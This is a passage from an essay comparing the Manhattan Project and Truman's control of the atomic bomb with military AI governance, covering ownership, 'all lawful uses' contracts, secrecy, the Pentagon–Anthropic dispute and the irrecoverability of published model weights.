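The clearest difference is ownership. A commentary in the South China Morning Post compared the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to combine the resources of the Department of Energy and technology companies, and concluded that the American state had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". An essay from the publisher CAFE said that the government had owned the atomic bomb and built it for a war that Congress had declared. "Tenant" is an overstatement, because the government could order every agency and military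 contractor to abandon a supplier. But Truman never had to bargain with a company for the bomb, so his case gives little direct guidance on whether a company may refuse the government.

The planners of the Hiroshima attack intended to destroy their target, whereas a company that releases an AI model to millions of people does not choose any victims. Anscombe's charge of murder therefore does not apply to a public release, and critics would have to accuse the company of recklessness instead. A military contract for "all lawful uses" is closer to the strike directive, which had an open-ended clause on additional bombs. Such a contract would also permit uses that nobody had considered when it was signed, though officials would still have to order each operation.

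The rules for military AI are much less secret than the bomb was. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued in the press, and their emails became court evidence. But the public still cannot see most of what the military does with AI. According to Hatz, researchers disagree about how useful secrecy is. Ord stressed that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, while others warned that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. In 1945, secrecy kept the plan to use the bomb from most Americans who might have challenged it.

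Truman depended on his subordinates for almost everything he knew about the bomb and its targets. With military AI, the supplier and the government each know things that the other does not. Amodei said that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. The military tests the models before using them and knows what it uses them for. Officials may therefore have full authority to decide and still need the supplier's warnings. This supports requiring suppliers to disclose what they know, but it does not show that they should also set the terms of use.

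The power to stop is also divided differently with AI. On 10 August 1945 Truman halted the atomic attacks with a single order. Anthropic can refuse to supply new models, but only the government can stop using the ones it already has. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy them and no one can reliably retrieve them. Hatz notes that researchers have found no direct nuclear parallel to that risk.
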